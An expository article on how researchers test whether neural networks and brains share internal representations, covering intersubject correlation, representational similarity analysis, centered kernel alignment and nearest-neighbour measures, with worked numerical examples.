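# Testing Whether Neural Networks Share Internal Representations

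## What it means for two networks to share a representation

Representational alignment is the extent to which the internal states of two information-processing systems agree. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes how several fields study it. Psychologists ask whether two people have the same concepts. Neuroscientists compare brain activity between people, between species, and between brains and computer models, while machine-learning researchers compare artificial networks with one another.

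In a typical study in any of these fields, researchers show two systems the same thousand photographs and use a formula to turn the two sets of responses into a score. If the score is high, they conclude that something inside the two systems is the same. What is the same depends on the formula, since different formulas can test different claims. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, covers more than thirty formulas.

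### Units, layers and response matrices

An artificial neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. Each position in that list is called a unit (many papers say "neuron"), and its value for a given input is the unit's activation. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step. This random starting state is called the seed. Two networks that differ only in seed have the same architecture, data and training objective, so they are the obvious first pair to compare.

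In a brain, the measured element may be a single cell (a neuron) or a voxel. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* defines a voxel as the small box of tissue, with sides in the range of millimetres, from which a functional MRI (fMRI) scan takes one reading. The scan measures blood oxygen, not the cells' own signals. According to *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, the reading trails neural activity by about 2 seconds and peaks after 5 or 6. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* treats each voxel as a weighted average of the neurons in and around it, so the data are already mixed before any analysis. The word "unit" can refer to any one measured element of a system, including a neuron or a voxel.

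The responses of a system with $d$ units to $n$ inputs form a response matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is the whole system's response to one input, which we can picture as a point in a space with $d$ axes. Each column is one unit's responses to all the inputs. A second system, given the same $n$ inputs, yields a second matrix $Y$, possibly with a different number of columns.

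Row 17 of $X$ and row 17 of $Y$ belong to the same photograph, but columns with the same number are generally unrelated. This difference between rows and columns causes most of the difficulty in comparing representations.

### How much two networks can share

For example, two networks with two units each might receive the same four inputs. Network A represents them as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the corners of a square. Network B's representation is A's rotated by 45 degrees, so the same inputs are at (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

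We can first compare the networks unit by unit. Across the four inputs, A's first unit takes the values 1, 0, −1, 0 and B's first unit 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71. Their correlation is 0.71. The other three pairings of a unit in A with a unit in B have correlations of 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. No unit in B is a copy of any unit in A, so reordering B's units would not make them match A's.

In both networks, adjacent corners are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart, so all six distances between inputs agree exactly. Using the same eight numbers per network, matching units would show a partial match, while comparing distances would show a perfect one.

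A third network, C, is A with its second unit multiplied by 3, so its inputs sit at (1, 0), (0, 3), (−1, 0) and (0, −3). Each unit in C correlates at exactly 1 with its counterpart in A, but the distances between inputs have changed a lot. Inputs 2 and 4 are now 6 apart and adjacent corners are 3.16 apart, while inputs 1 and 3 are still 2 apart. As a result, input 3, which was the farthest from input 1 in A, is the closest to it in C.

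A fourth kind of comparison uses probes. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some property of the input from a network's activations, while the network itself stays frozen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the units, plus a constant. Suppose the probe must distinguish inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. In A, adding the two units gives 1, 1, −1, −1, which separates the classes. In B, 1.41 times the second unit gives the same four scores, and in C, the first unit plus a third of the second gives them too. All three networks contain the same linearly readable information, though the probe needs different weights for each. Neuroscientists care about this kind of readability because a single downstream neuron could plausibly compute such a sum; *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that researchers sometimes call such information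 "explicit".

| What the networks share | Changes that count as no change | A and B (rotated) | A and C (one unit stretched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same units | Rescaling or shifting a unit | No | Yes |
| The same units in another order | The above, plus reordering | No | Yes |
| The same geometry | Rotation, reflection, shift, uniform scaling | Yes | No |
| The same linearly readable information | Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Yes | Yes |
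| The same nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps each input's closest inputs closest | Yes | No |
| The same behaviour | Anything that later layers undo | Possible | Possible |

The rows can't be ranked from least to most strict, because C passes the unit test and fails the geometry test, while B does the reverse. C passes the unit test only because correlation ignores scale, and it would fail a comparison of raw activations. A claim that two networks have similar representations therefore needs to specify which row it refers to.

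Muttenthaler and colleagues give a less simplified example of the same conflict. One system encodes signal A in 99% of its neurons and signal B in 1%, and another has the proportions reversed. Both contain exactly the same information, and linear regression from one to the other scores them as identical, but representational similarity analysis, which compares distances, scores them as very different.

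The gap between geometry and readability is narrower in practice than the table suggests. Probes usually penalise large weights, so a signal in a weak unit is harder to read than one in a strong unit. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) relates geometry to readability by fitting the best penalised linear readout of a given target from each system, comparing the two outputs, and averaging over many random targets. If the two response matrices nearly coincide after the best rotation, the average difference between readouts must be small. The converse does not hold in general, but it does when a few directions carry most of each system's variance.

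Behaviour is the odd one out, since it concerns what a network puts out and not its hidden layers. Still, identical behaviour does constrain the last hidden layer. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two language models that give identical scores to every possible output, for every input. Each model gets its scores by multiplying its final hidden vector $h$ by a readout matrix $\Lambda$, so

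$$\Lambda_* h_*(x) = \Lambda h(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

If the two hidden layers have the same width, neither readout matrix discards any direction, and the hidden vectors together span the whole space, solving this equation for $h_*$ gives $h$ multiplied by an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. A readout with a bias term adds a constant shift. Networks that behave this similarly therefore have the same linearly readable information at the final layer. Two separately trained models will not meet the condition exactly, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version.

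Two networks can produce identical outputs even if their earlier layers represent the inputs differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare this to quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps. In most experiments, "same behaviour" also means something much weaker than identical scores, such as picking the same label on a test set. Klabunde and colleagues point out that two classifiers may agree because the inputs are easy. It is safer to infer different representations from different outputs, since the representations must then differ at some layer unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the difference.

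### Choosing the allowed transformations

The second column of the table lists what one can call the allowed transformations: the changes to a response matrix that a measure treats as no change at all. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, turn this into a recipe. Pick a set $\mathcal{G}$ of allowed transformations, find the member that brings $Y$ as close as possible to $X$, and report the distance that remains:

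$$d(X, Y) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert X - Y T \rVert.$$

If $\mathcal{G}$ contains only reorderings of the units, networks A and B are 1.53 apart (each matrix has length 2 on the same scale). If it contains all rotations and reflections, they are 0 apart. The recipe gives a proper distance only if $\mathcal{G}$ is a group of transformations that preserve lengths, so stretches like the one in C do not qualify directly. Williams and colleagues handle stretches by rescaling each matrix to have equal variance in every direction before rotating.

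Researchers agree that two representations should count as the same if they differ only in the order of their units, because swapping two units in a layer along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. They disagree about which other transformations to allow. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) present an argument, which they credit to Raghu and colleagues, for allowing every invertible linear map. The next layer can absorb the inverse map into its weights, so the output stays the same. Kornblith and colleagues then argue against allowing every such map.

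Their first objection is that a measure that allows all linear maps gives every representation the same score when the layers have at least as many units as there are inputs and the rows of each response matrix are linearly independent. Some linear map then turns any such matrix into any other. This is a problem for convolutional networks (the standard design for images), where a layer can have more units than the training set has examples. The second objection is that training does not treat all linear maps alike. Gradient descent learns along high-variance directions first, so a map that changes the variances can change the course of training, but rotating the inputs of a linear model does not. Kornblith and colleagues also show that two networks with different seeds have similar high-variance directions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. That evidence is a plot of one layer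 in one pair of networks, so I read it as an illustration more than a measurement.

Rotation has since become a common compromise. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) uses it by default because it ignores the arbitrary choice of axes and preserves every distance between inputs. But rotation can be too strict for some architectures. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives an example from the transformer, the design behind most language models. Its attention step takes the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix and every key by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves all the dot products, and therefore the model's output, unchanged. But it can change the angles and distances between query vectors, so a rotation-based score could report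 a difference between two models that compute the same function.

Yao and colleagues also point out that allowing more transformations leaves fewer properties that anyone can attribute to the representation. If we allow all linear maps, it is no longer meaningful to say that two concepts point in perpendicular directions, because some allowed map will make them not perpendicular. The arguments about training and architecture are compatible, since the first concerns what training tends to produce and the second concerns what the model's function determines. A high rotation-level score is informative anywhere in the network, but we learn little from a low one at a query or key vector.

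Researchers call a measure "invariant" to the transformations it ignores. The same word also describes experimental findings, which can cause confusion. For example, an experiment might find that a network's response is invariant when a photographed dog moves to the left, or that a brain region's response is invariant from one person to the next. But when a score is invariant to rotating the units, that follows from the formula the analyst chose and would be true whatever the data.

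### Two designs and one inference

One way to test for sharing is to give two systems the same $n$ inputs. The pair can be two networks trained from different seeds, two model families, or a brain and a model. The rows of the two response matrices then correspond, because each row is one input, but the columns do not, so the test must specify which transformations are allowed. Comparisons between people's brains are a partial exception, because anatomy roughly matches the columns and researchers can correlate responses at the same location across people (intersubject correlation).

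An experimenter can instead fix the network and vary the inputs, for example by giving one language model a set of English sentences and then their French translations. The columns already correspond because they are the same units, but the experimenter has to match the rows, either by pairing each sentence with its translation or by labelling both sets for some property. A probe trained to predict that property from the English sentences can then be run on the French ones without retraining. If it still works, the network codes the property in a similar way in both languages.

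In both designs, researchers infer that the two systems, or the two conditions, share the kind of structure the measure tests because their responses agree more than they would if they were organised independently. But agreement can have other causes. Beach photographs are bright, for example, so any two systems that pass brightness along will place them close together, whatever else the systems do. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) examines a subtler way that the choice of inputs can mislead.

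Even when two networks do share an internal state, their agreement does not establish what that state represents. Landau and Keren (2026) make this point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* with an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. Correlation alone cannot show whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses and is always right. A second network with the same pattern does not help, because it also responds to the dimly lit horse. Landau and Keren argue that choosing between these interpretations requires evidence about how later parts of the system use the state, which a response matrix does not record.

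## Correlating responses across subjects

Intersubject correlation (ISC) is the most direct test of whether brains respond alike. Several people watch the same film or hear the same story, and a researcher correlates activity at one brain location in one person with activity at the same location in another. In a conventional fMRI analysis, researchers must predict the response before the experiment starts, which is feasible for a flashing light but nearly impossible for half an hour of a western film. ISC instead uses one person's recording as the prediction for another's.

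*Intersubject Synchronization of Cortical Activity During Natural Vision* (Hasson, Nir and colleagues, 2004) introduced the method. Five people watched 30 minutes of *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* in a scanner, free to move their eyes. The researchers mapped every brain onto a standard set of anatomical coordinates and blurred the images with a 12 mm filter, which hides small mismatches between brains. They then used each voxel's time course (its series of readings over the film) to predict the time course of the same voxel in another person. On average across the ten pairs, 29% of the surface of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, showed a significant correlation. The correlation was negligible when five people lay in the dark with their eyes closed for ten minutes, so the scanner and the processing steps did not produce the correlation seen during the film.

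Shared reactions to startling events, such as gunshots, explain only part of the correlation between viewers. Hasson and colleagues found a widespread wave of activity that peaked at surprising and emotionally charged scenes, but after they removed it, 24% of the cortical surface still correlated. The remaining activity differed by region. One area known for its response to faces peaked almost entirely at close-ups of faces, and another, near the part of the cortex that handles touch, peaked when characters did delicate things with their hands. Some areas, including much of prefrontal cortex, consistently did not correlate between viewers.

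### What the correlation measures

It is tempting to conclude that those areas ignored the film. To see why that doesn't follow, it helps to split the response into parts, as Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, do in their tutorial. For one voxel in person A,

$$x_A(t) = a\,c(t) + p\,\mathrm{id}_A(t) + \varepsilon_A(t).$$

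Here $c(t)$ is the response that the stimulus causes in everyone. The idiosyncratic part, $\mathrm{id}_A(t)$, is also caused by the stimulus, but its timing and strength are specific to A, perhaps because a scene brings back a memory. The last term is everything unrelated to the stimulus, such as breathing, head movements and unrelated thoughts.

Suppose that $x_A$, $c$ and $\mathrm{id}_A$ are standardised, with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $a$ is then A's loading on the shared part, and person B has a loading $b$. The correlation of two standardised signals is the average over time of their product. Multiplying out $x_A x_B$ gives nine terms. Eight of them multiply components that do not systematically vary together, so in a long recording they average to about zero. The ninth is $ab\,c(t)^2$, and $c(t)^2$ averages to 1, which leaves

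$$r_{AB} = ab.$$

Loadings of 0.7 in both people give a correlation of 0.49. The shared part accounts for $0.7^2$, or 49%, of the variance in each person, so when the loadings are equal, the correlation equals the fraction of each person's variance that is shared.

The tutorial gives a relation that looks different, $r_{AB}^2 \sim \alpha_A \alpha_B$. It agrees with the derivation if each $\alpha$ is a share of variance, since then $\alpha_A = a^2$, $\alpha_B = b^2$ and the product is $(ab)^2$. The tutorial's worked example fits this reading, because a shared part of 0.5 gives a correlation of 0.5 between two people. However, its simulation uses $\alpha$ as a mixing weight, adding $\alpha$ times the shared signal to $1-\alpha$ times the noise. Both readings give a correlation of 0.5 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, but when $\alpha$ is 0.7, two simulated responses would correlate at about 0.84 instead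 of 0.7.

A researcher can also correlate each person's responses with the average of everyone else's. Averaging many people cancels most of what is specific to each person, so the average approaches $c(t)$ and the correlation approaches $a$ instead of $ab$. In the tutorial's example, this raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.71, even though the brain responses are the same. With only four other people, the average is still noisy and the correlation is about 0.63. ISC values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers averaged in the same way.

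Significance tests must account for slow drift in brain signals, because two unrelated slow signals can correlate by accident. They must also account for overlap between pairs, since each person contributes to many of them. Nastase and colleagues recommend either shifting each time course by a random interval and recomputing the score, repeated thousands of times, or resampling people rather than pairs.

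### Strong responses that score zero

If $a$ is zero, the correlation is zero however large $p$ is. A region can therefore respond strongly to the film in every viewer and still have no ISC, if the time course of the response is unrelated across viewers.

In an experiment described in *Reliability of cortical activity during natural stimulation* (Hasson, Malach and Heeger, 2010), viewers watched silent films played forwards and backwards. Their eye movements were consistent in both conditions, and the size of the brain response was indistinguishable between the two conditions in every area. But in several areas beyond the early visual ones, the time courses were much less reproducible for the backward films, a difference that an analysis of response size alone would have missed. Hasson and colleagues suggest that viewers kept trying to make sense of what they saw and arrived at different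 interpretations, even from one viewing to the next.

Showing one person the film twice recovers part of what ISC discards. If the idiosyncratic part of the response repeats exactly, the correlation between the two viewings is $a^2 + p^2$. With $a = 0.7$ and $p = 0.6$, one person's responses would correlate at 0.85 across the two viewings, while two people's responses would correlate at 0.49. The difference of 0.36 is the idiosyncratic share. Real data will tend to understate this share, because people habituate to a film and a stray memory may not recur at the same moment.

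The comparison has been most useful in autism research. The same review by Hasson and colleagues reports that autistic adults' responses to the Leone film correlated weakly between individuals but strongly between each person's two viewings. Averaging the responses across autistic viewers produced a typical time course. These results point to a large $p$, since noise would also have lowered the correlation between repeat viewings. However, a 2026 systematic review, *Naturalistic stimuli in neuroimaging studies of autism spectrum disorder*, cites a study in which autistic participants had higher ISC than others in two regions, and cautions against treating reduced ISC as a general property of autism.

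ISC depends on the film as well as the viewers. In the 2010 review, about 45% of the cortex responded reliably to the Leone film, compared with less than 5% for an unedited concert video shot from one fixed camera. Leipold, Ravi Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inter-subject correlations and their behavioral associations vary across movies* that most studies linking ISC to clinical groups or to behaviour have used a single film, so their results may not carry over to other films.

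### A check against a conventional model

ISC is most useful where no model of the stimulus exists, so it is hard to validate. Pajula, Kauppi and Tohka (2012), in *Inter-Subject Correlation in fMRI*, tested ISC on simple tasks for which a model exists. They used scans of 37 people who had each done five tasks, including copying hand positions, remembering abstract designs and thinking of verbs for pictures. Each task alternated with a control task in 28-second blocks. The conventional model predicted that activity would rise and fall with the blocks, after allowing for the delay in blood flow.

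Across the brain, ISC correlated with the absolute value of the model's statistic at 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.69 to 0.83 depending on the task. Pajula and colleagues also compared the sets of voxels that each method marked as active, using the Dice index, which is twice the number of shared voxels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It averaged 0.73, where 1 is perfect overlap. When they kept the sign of the model's statistic, the correlations fell to between 0.50 and 0.74, as expected, because ISC is positive whether a region's activity rises in everyone or falls in everyone.

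The agreement is real, but the experimental design accounts for part of it. Nastase and colleagues warn that if a recording alternates between stimulus and rest, the alternation drives the correlation, and the ISC map resembles a conventional activation map. Pajula and colleagues used a control task instead of rest, but their design alternates in a similar way, whereas a film does not. They also ran simulations in which the active voxels were known. ISC recovered these voxels nearly as well as the model did (average Dice 0.76 against 0.81) and did poorly only at the highest noise level. But every simulated person had the same response, so the simulations did not include the idiosyncratic responses that ISC would miss.

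### Correlating regions and patterns

The derivation also holds when the two voxels are in different places. Intersubject functional correlation compares region $x$ in person A with region $y$ in person B. Within one brain, breathing and head motion can make activity in distant regions rise and fall together. A's breathing is mostly unrelated to B's, so correlating across people removes most of this effect, though some can remain if a tense scene makes the whole audience hold its breath. Ordinary correlations between regions within one brain look much the same whether people are resting or following a story. According to Nastase and colleagues, the correlations across people disappear at rest and are robust during the story.

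The stimuli can differ too, as long as they share content. The tutorial describes an experiment in which researchers correlated the responses of Russian speakers listening to a story with those of English speakers listening to its translation, to find brain regions that respond to the plot in either language.

A researcher can also correlate across space instead of time, by comparing subjects' patterns of activity over neighbouring voxels at one moment of the film. This tests anatomical correspondence more strictly, because it depends on small-scale layout that blurring would erase. Zhang and Farivar (2020), in *Intersubject Spatial Pattern Correlations During Movie Viewing Are Stimulus-Driven and Nonuniform*, used this method with 54 people who watched short clips of underwater life while fixating on a cross. They aligned the brains by anatomy alone. Within circles of 5 mm radius, 2.7% of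 the cortex had significantly similar patterns across people, and this rose to 10% with a 9 mm radius.

Those correlations averaged only about 0.02 in the early visual areas and less than 0.01 in later ones. A correlation of 0.02 means that one person's pattern predicts 0.04% of the variance in another's. Still, the clips were producing the similarity, since patterns from flat and 3D showings of the same clip matched at 9.9% of locations, and patterns from two different clips at 0.03%. Time courses from flat and 3D showings matched at 51% of locations, which Zhang and Farivar take as a sign that spatial patterns are more sensitive to small changes in the stimulus. That may be right, but only about a tenth of the cortex had a detectable shared pattern, so a noisier measure could produce the same gap. And since nobody saw exactly the same clip twice, the data can't be used to separate noise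 from real differences in layout.

### Treating seeds as subjects

The same logic applies to artificial networks if each seed counts as a subject. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) study networks this way in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* and find substantial differences in the intermediate and higher layers of networks that classify images about equally well. For ISC, inputs replace time points, so a unit's "time course" is its column in the response matrix.

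A trained network with frozen weights and any random components switched off produces the same activations every time it receives the same input. The noise term is therefore zero, and if a unit's activation varies across inputs, its responses to two runs of the same inputs correlate at exactly 1. If two units have equal loadings and correlate at 0.49, the other 51% of each unit's variance must be idiosyncratic, whereas in a brain some unknown part of that 51% would be noise.

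But ISC also requires knowing which location in B to compare with a given location in A. For brains, anatomy provides an approximate match. Two networks with the same architecture have matching layers, but unit 17 in one does not correspond to unit 17 in the other. Any other unit in the layer could have learned unit 17's role, and which one does depends partly on the random seed. In convolutional networks the image positions do correspond, but the channels, which are the different features computed at each position, do not. In the earlier example, the two units of network A respond 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1 to the four inputs. Swapping them need not change what the network computes, but the correlation between the original and swapped networks is zero at each position.

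The exception is a pair of networks fine-tuned from one base model. Both start from the same trained weights, so if fine-tuning changes those weights only modestly, unit 17 should keep much the same role in both.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, separately trained 40 image classifiers, ten for each combination of two architectures and two datasets. They compared one network's response to each image with another network's response to every image, pairing units by position. This comparison, the spatial-pattern version of inter-subject correlation (ISC), showed no meaningful structure until they fitted a rotation for each network using the shared response model, a technique from brain imaging.

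Correspondence between brains is also a matter of degree. Nastase and colleagues note that centimetre-scale maps are fairly consistent across people, but that anatomy cannot align finer maps, so researchers use functional methods such as hyperalignment. *Invariant inter-subject relational structures in the human visual cortex* (2024) reports a search for the best one-to-one matching of recording sites between pairs of patients. The best matching gave only a small positive similarity, although it held up in a separate validation set. Some sites may have had no counterpart among those recorded in the other patient.

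In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues correlate every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of the other, without relying on position. The resulting table resembles the region-by-region table for brains, but its diagonal has no special meaning, so one has to search the table for any matches. Another option is to compare the distances between inputs, which doesn't require pairing units. These distances agreed exactly for networks A and B in the earlier example.

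## Comparing the distances between inputs

Four photographs give six distances, one per pair, whether the system is a network with two thousand units or a patch of brain with ninety voxels. Researchers can therefore compare two systems' lists of distances entry by entry.

Edelman stated the idea in the title of a 1998 paper, "Representation is representation of similarities". He and his colleagues also applied it to fMRI data. *Examining Similarity Structure* reports that the arrangement of object categories in the responses of human visual cortex closely resembled the arrangement derived from people's similarity judgements. In 2008 Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a general procedure, representational similarity analysis (RSA). *Representational maps in the brain* describes an early application that compared inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, in humans and monkeys.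 The human data were fMRI voxels and the monkey data were recordings of single cells, so there was no sensible way to pair the units.

### Representational similarity analysis

RSA begins with a dissimilarity matrix for each system. This is a table with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, where the entry $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the system's responses to inputs $i$ and $j$. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as a record of which distinctions between stimuli a representation emphasises. The table is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, so the upper triangle, with $n(n-1)/2$ entries, holds everything. The second step is to write out each system's upper triangle as a list and correlate the two lists:

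$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}\big(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

For network A, the square from the earlier example, the list of distances is 1.41, 2, 1.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41. Network B, the rotated square, has the same list, so their correlation is 1. Network C, with one unit stretched, has 3.16, 2, 3.16, 3.16, 6, 3.16. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between A and C is 0.32. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances, is 0. In A, inputs 1 and 3 are tied with inputs 2 and 4 for farthest apart. In C, inputs 2 and 4 are still the farthest apart, but inputs 1 and 3 are the closest together, and the two effects cancel.

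Researchers also have to choose a distance. Klabunde and colleagues report that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns, then compared the tables with Spearman correlation. This "correlation distance" is still common, but it can change when a representation is rotated, because it subtracts each pattern's average over units, and that average depends on the choice of axes. For example, B is A rotated by 45 degrees, which moves input 1 from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). Both units now have the same value, so the pattern's correlation with any other pattern is undefined. Rotation does not change Euclidean distance.

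### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table of similarities instead of distances. In the common linear version, the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their responses, after subtracting each unit's mean over all inputs. The full table is $K = XX^\top$ for one system and $L = YY^\top$ for the other. Kornblith and colleagues give the score as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} = \frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}},$$

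where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The right-hand form treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two. In the left-hand form, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one system and every unit in the other (up to a constant that cancels), which is why no unit needs a partner.

Rotating the units replaces $X$ with $XQ$, where $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix. This leaves the similarity table unchanged, because $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Multiplying all of $X$ by a constant $c$ multiplies the table by $c^2$, which the denominator cancels, but the denominator does not cancel the effect of stretching a single unit. For A and C, the numerator is 40 and the denominator is 2.83 × 18.11, so CKA is 0.78.

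Statisticians have known linear CKA since the 1970s as the RV coefficient, which generalises the squared correlation to sets of variables. If each system has a single unit, CKA is the square of the correlation between the two units. Two units with a correlation of 0.7 have a CKA of 0.49, so it is risky to compare CKA values with RSA values as if both were correlations.

The two methods are close relatives. *From Plato to Aristotle*, a 2026 paper on alignment measures, writes squared distances in terms of dot products:

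$$D_{ij}^2 = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}.$$

The term $K_{ii}$ is the same across row $i$, and $K_{jj}$ is the same down column $j$, so centring the rows and columns of the table removes both and leaves −2 times the centred dot products. Linear CKA is the cosine between two tables centred this way. *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes this centring step. Ordinary RSA subtracts one overall mean, leaves out the diagonal and often uses unsquared distances, so it can give 0.32 where CKA gives 0.78.

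### Mutual nearest neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) discards most of the table. For each input $i$, it takes the set $N_k(i)$ of the $k$ inputs closest to it in each system, counts how many the two sets have in common, and averages:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)\rvert}{k}.$$

Suppose networks P and Q each have a single unit. P's unit responds to three dog photographs with 0, 1 and 3 and to three car photographs with 20, 21 and 23. Q's unit responds to the same photographs, in the same order, with 0, 3 and 1, then 20, 23 and 21. With $k=1$, the nearest neighbours of dogs 1, 2 and 3 are dogs 2, 1 and 2 in P, and dogs 3, 3 and 1 in Q. The cars follow the same pattern, so no photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, and mKNN is 0. With $k=2$, each photograph's neighbours are the other two in its category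 in both networks, so mKNN is 1.

RSA and CKA both give P and Q a score of 0.97, because the gap between dogs and cars is much larger than the changes from reshuffling within each category. The scores can also be low even when every photograph keeps its nearest neighbour. Suppose a one-unit network places two dogs at 0 and 1, two cars at 10 and 11, and two boats at 30 and 31, and another network swaps the positions of the cars and the boats. RSA is then 0.04 and CKA is 0.02.

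| Pair of networks | RSA (Pearson) | Linear CKA | mKNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 ($k=2$) |
| A and C: one unit stretched | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.75 ($k=2$) |
| P and Q: reshuffled within categories | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 ($k=1$) |
| Cars and boats exchanged | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 ($k=1$) |

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which argues that large models are converging, relies on mKNN. Its first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, and it describes CKA's definition of alignment as very strict. However, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the mKNN score rises trivially to 1 as $k$ approaches the number of inputs, so a score means little without both numbers.

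### What each score weighs most

The weighting inside CKA becomes visible if we break each representation into its principal directions, the perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they carry. Let $\lambda_i^X$ be the variance of $X$ along its $i$th direction (up to a constant) and $u_i^X$ the positions of all the inputs along it, scaled to length 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that

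$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}.$$

CKA weights agreement along a direction by the product of that direction's variances in the two networks. If one direction has ten times the variance of another in both networks, agreement along the first counts a hundred times as much. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA because they agree on a few dominant directions, even if the rest of their activity is unrelated.

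RSA gives each pair of inputs one entry, so the result depends heavily on the mix of inputs. With 1,000 images in ten equal categories, about 90% of the distances are between images in different categories. Large distances have more influence on a Pearson correlation if they vary more, and using Spearman correlation reduces that influence. By contrast, mKNN uses only each input's $k$ nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) stresses that mKNN also ignores how far away those neighbours are.

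These differences are sometimes small in real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) reports that alignment scores across brain regions correlated at 0.99 between Pearson and Spearman RSA, and at 0.91 between Pearson RSA and CKA. CKA gave higher scores to a region of high-level visual cortex and lower scores to early visual cortex. The paper attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

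### Matching layers across seeds

Earlier work had suggested that networks trained from different seeds have little in common in their intermediate layers. Kornblith and colleagues suspected that the similarity measures were at fault, and in 2019 they proposed a sanity check for them. If two networks differ only in seed, layer 5 of the first should be more similar to layer 5 of the second than to any of the second's other layers.

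"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" compared ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure matched a layer to the corresponding layer in another network. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) was right 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sums of units that correlate best between two networks, was right 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, depending on how the correlations were averaged. CCA weights a direction with almost no variance as heavily as a dominant one, which seems to have hidden the correspondence between layers in these networks.

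This result did a lot to make CKA a standard tool, but the test only checks relative similarity. A measure passes if, by that measure, layer 5 of one network is closer to layer 5 of another than to layer 4 or 6, even if none of them is very close. CKA's advantage also depended on the architecture. In transformers, all the measures matched layers with some success, and one version of CCA did slightly better than linear CKA.

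The more informative finding is that the two networks' similarity tables agreed only on the high-variance directions. Kornblith and colleagues found this by checking, direction by direction, whether one table acted like the other. In the second-to-last layer, which has 64 units, the shared part had about ten dimensions, close to the number of categories in CIFAR-10, which is ten.

### Ten seeds and forty-five pairs

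Mehrer and colleagues studied the same question with RSA, and their results help explain that number. They trained ten instances of each of two small image classifiers, All-CNN-C and All-CNN-7, on CIFAR-10. Instances of the same architecture differed only in their random seed and saw the images in the same order. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9% for All-CNN-C and from 77.6% to 78.95% for All-CNN-7.

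Mehrer and colleagues then gave each of the ten instances 1,000 test images, 100 from each category, and computed a dissimilarity matrix for each layer using correlation distance. For each of the 45 pairs of instances, they correlated the 499,500 distances in the upper triangle of one matrix with those in the other and squared the result, which gives the share of variance that the two matrices have in common.

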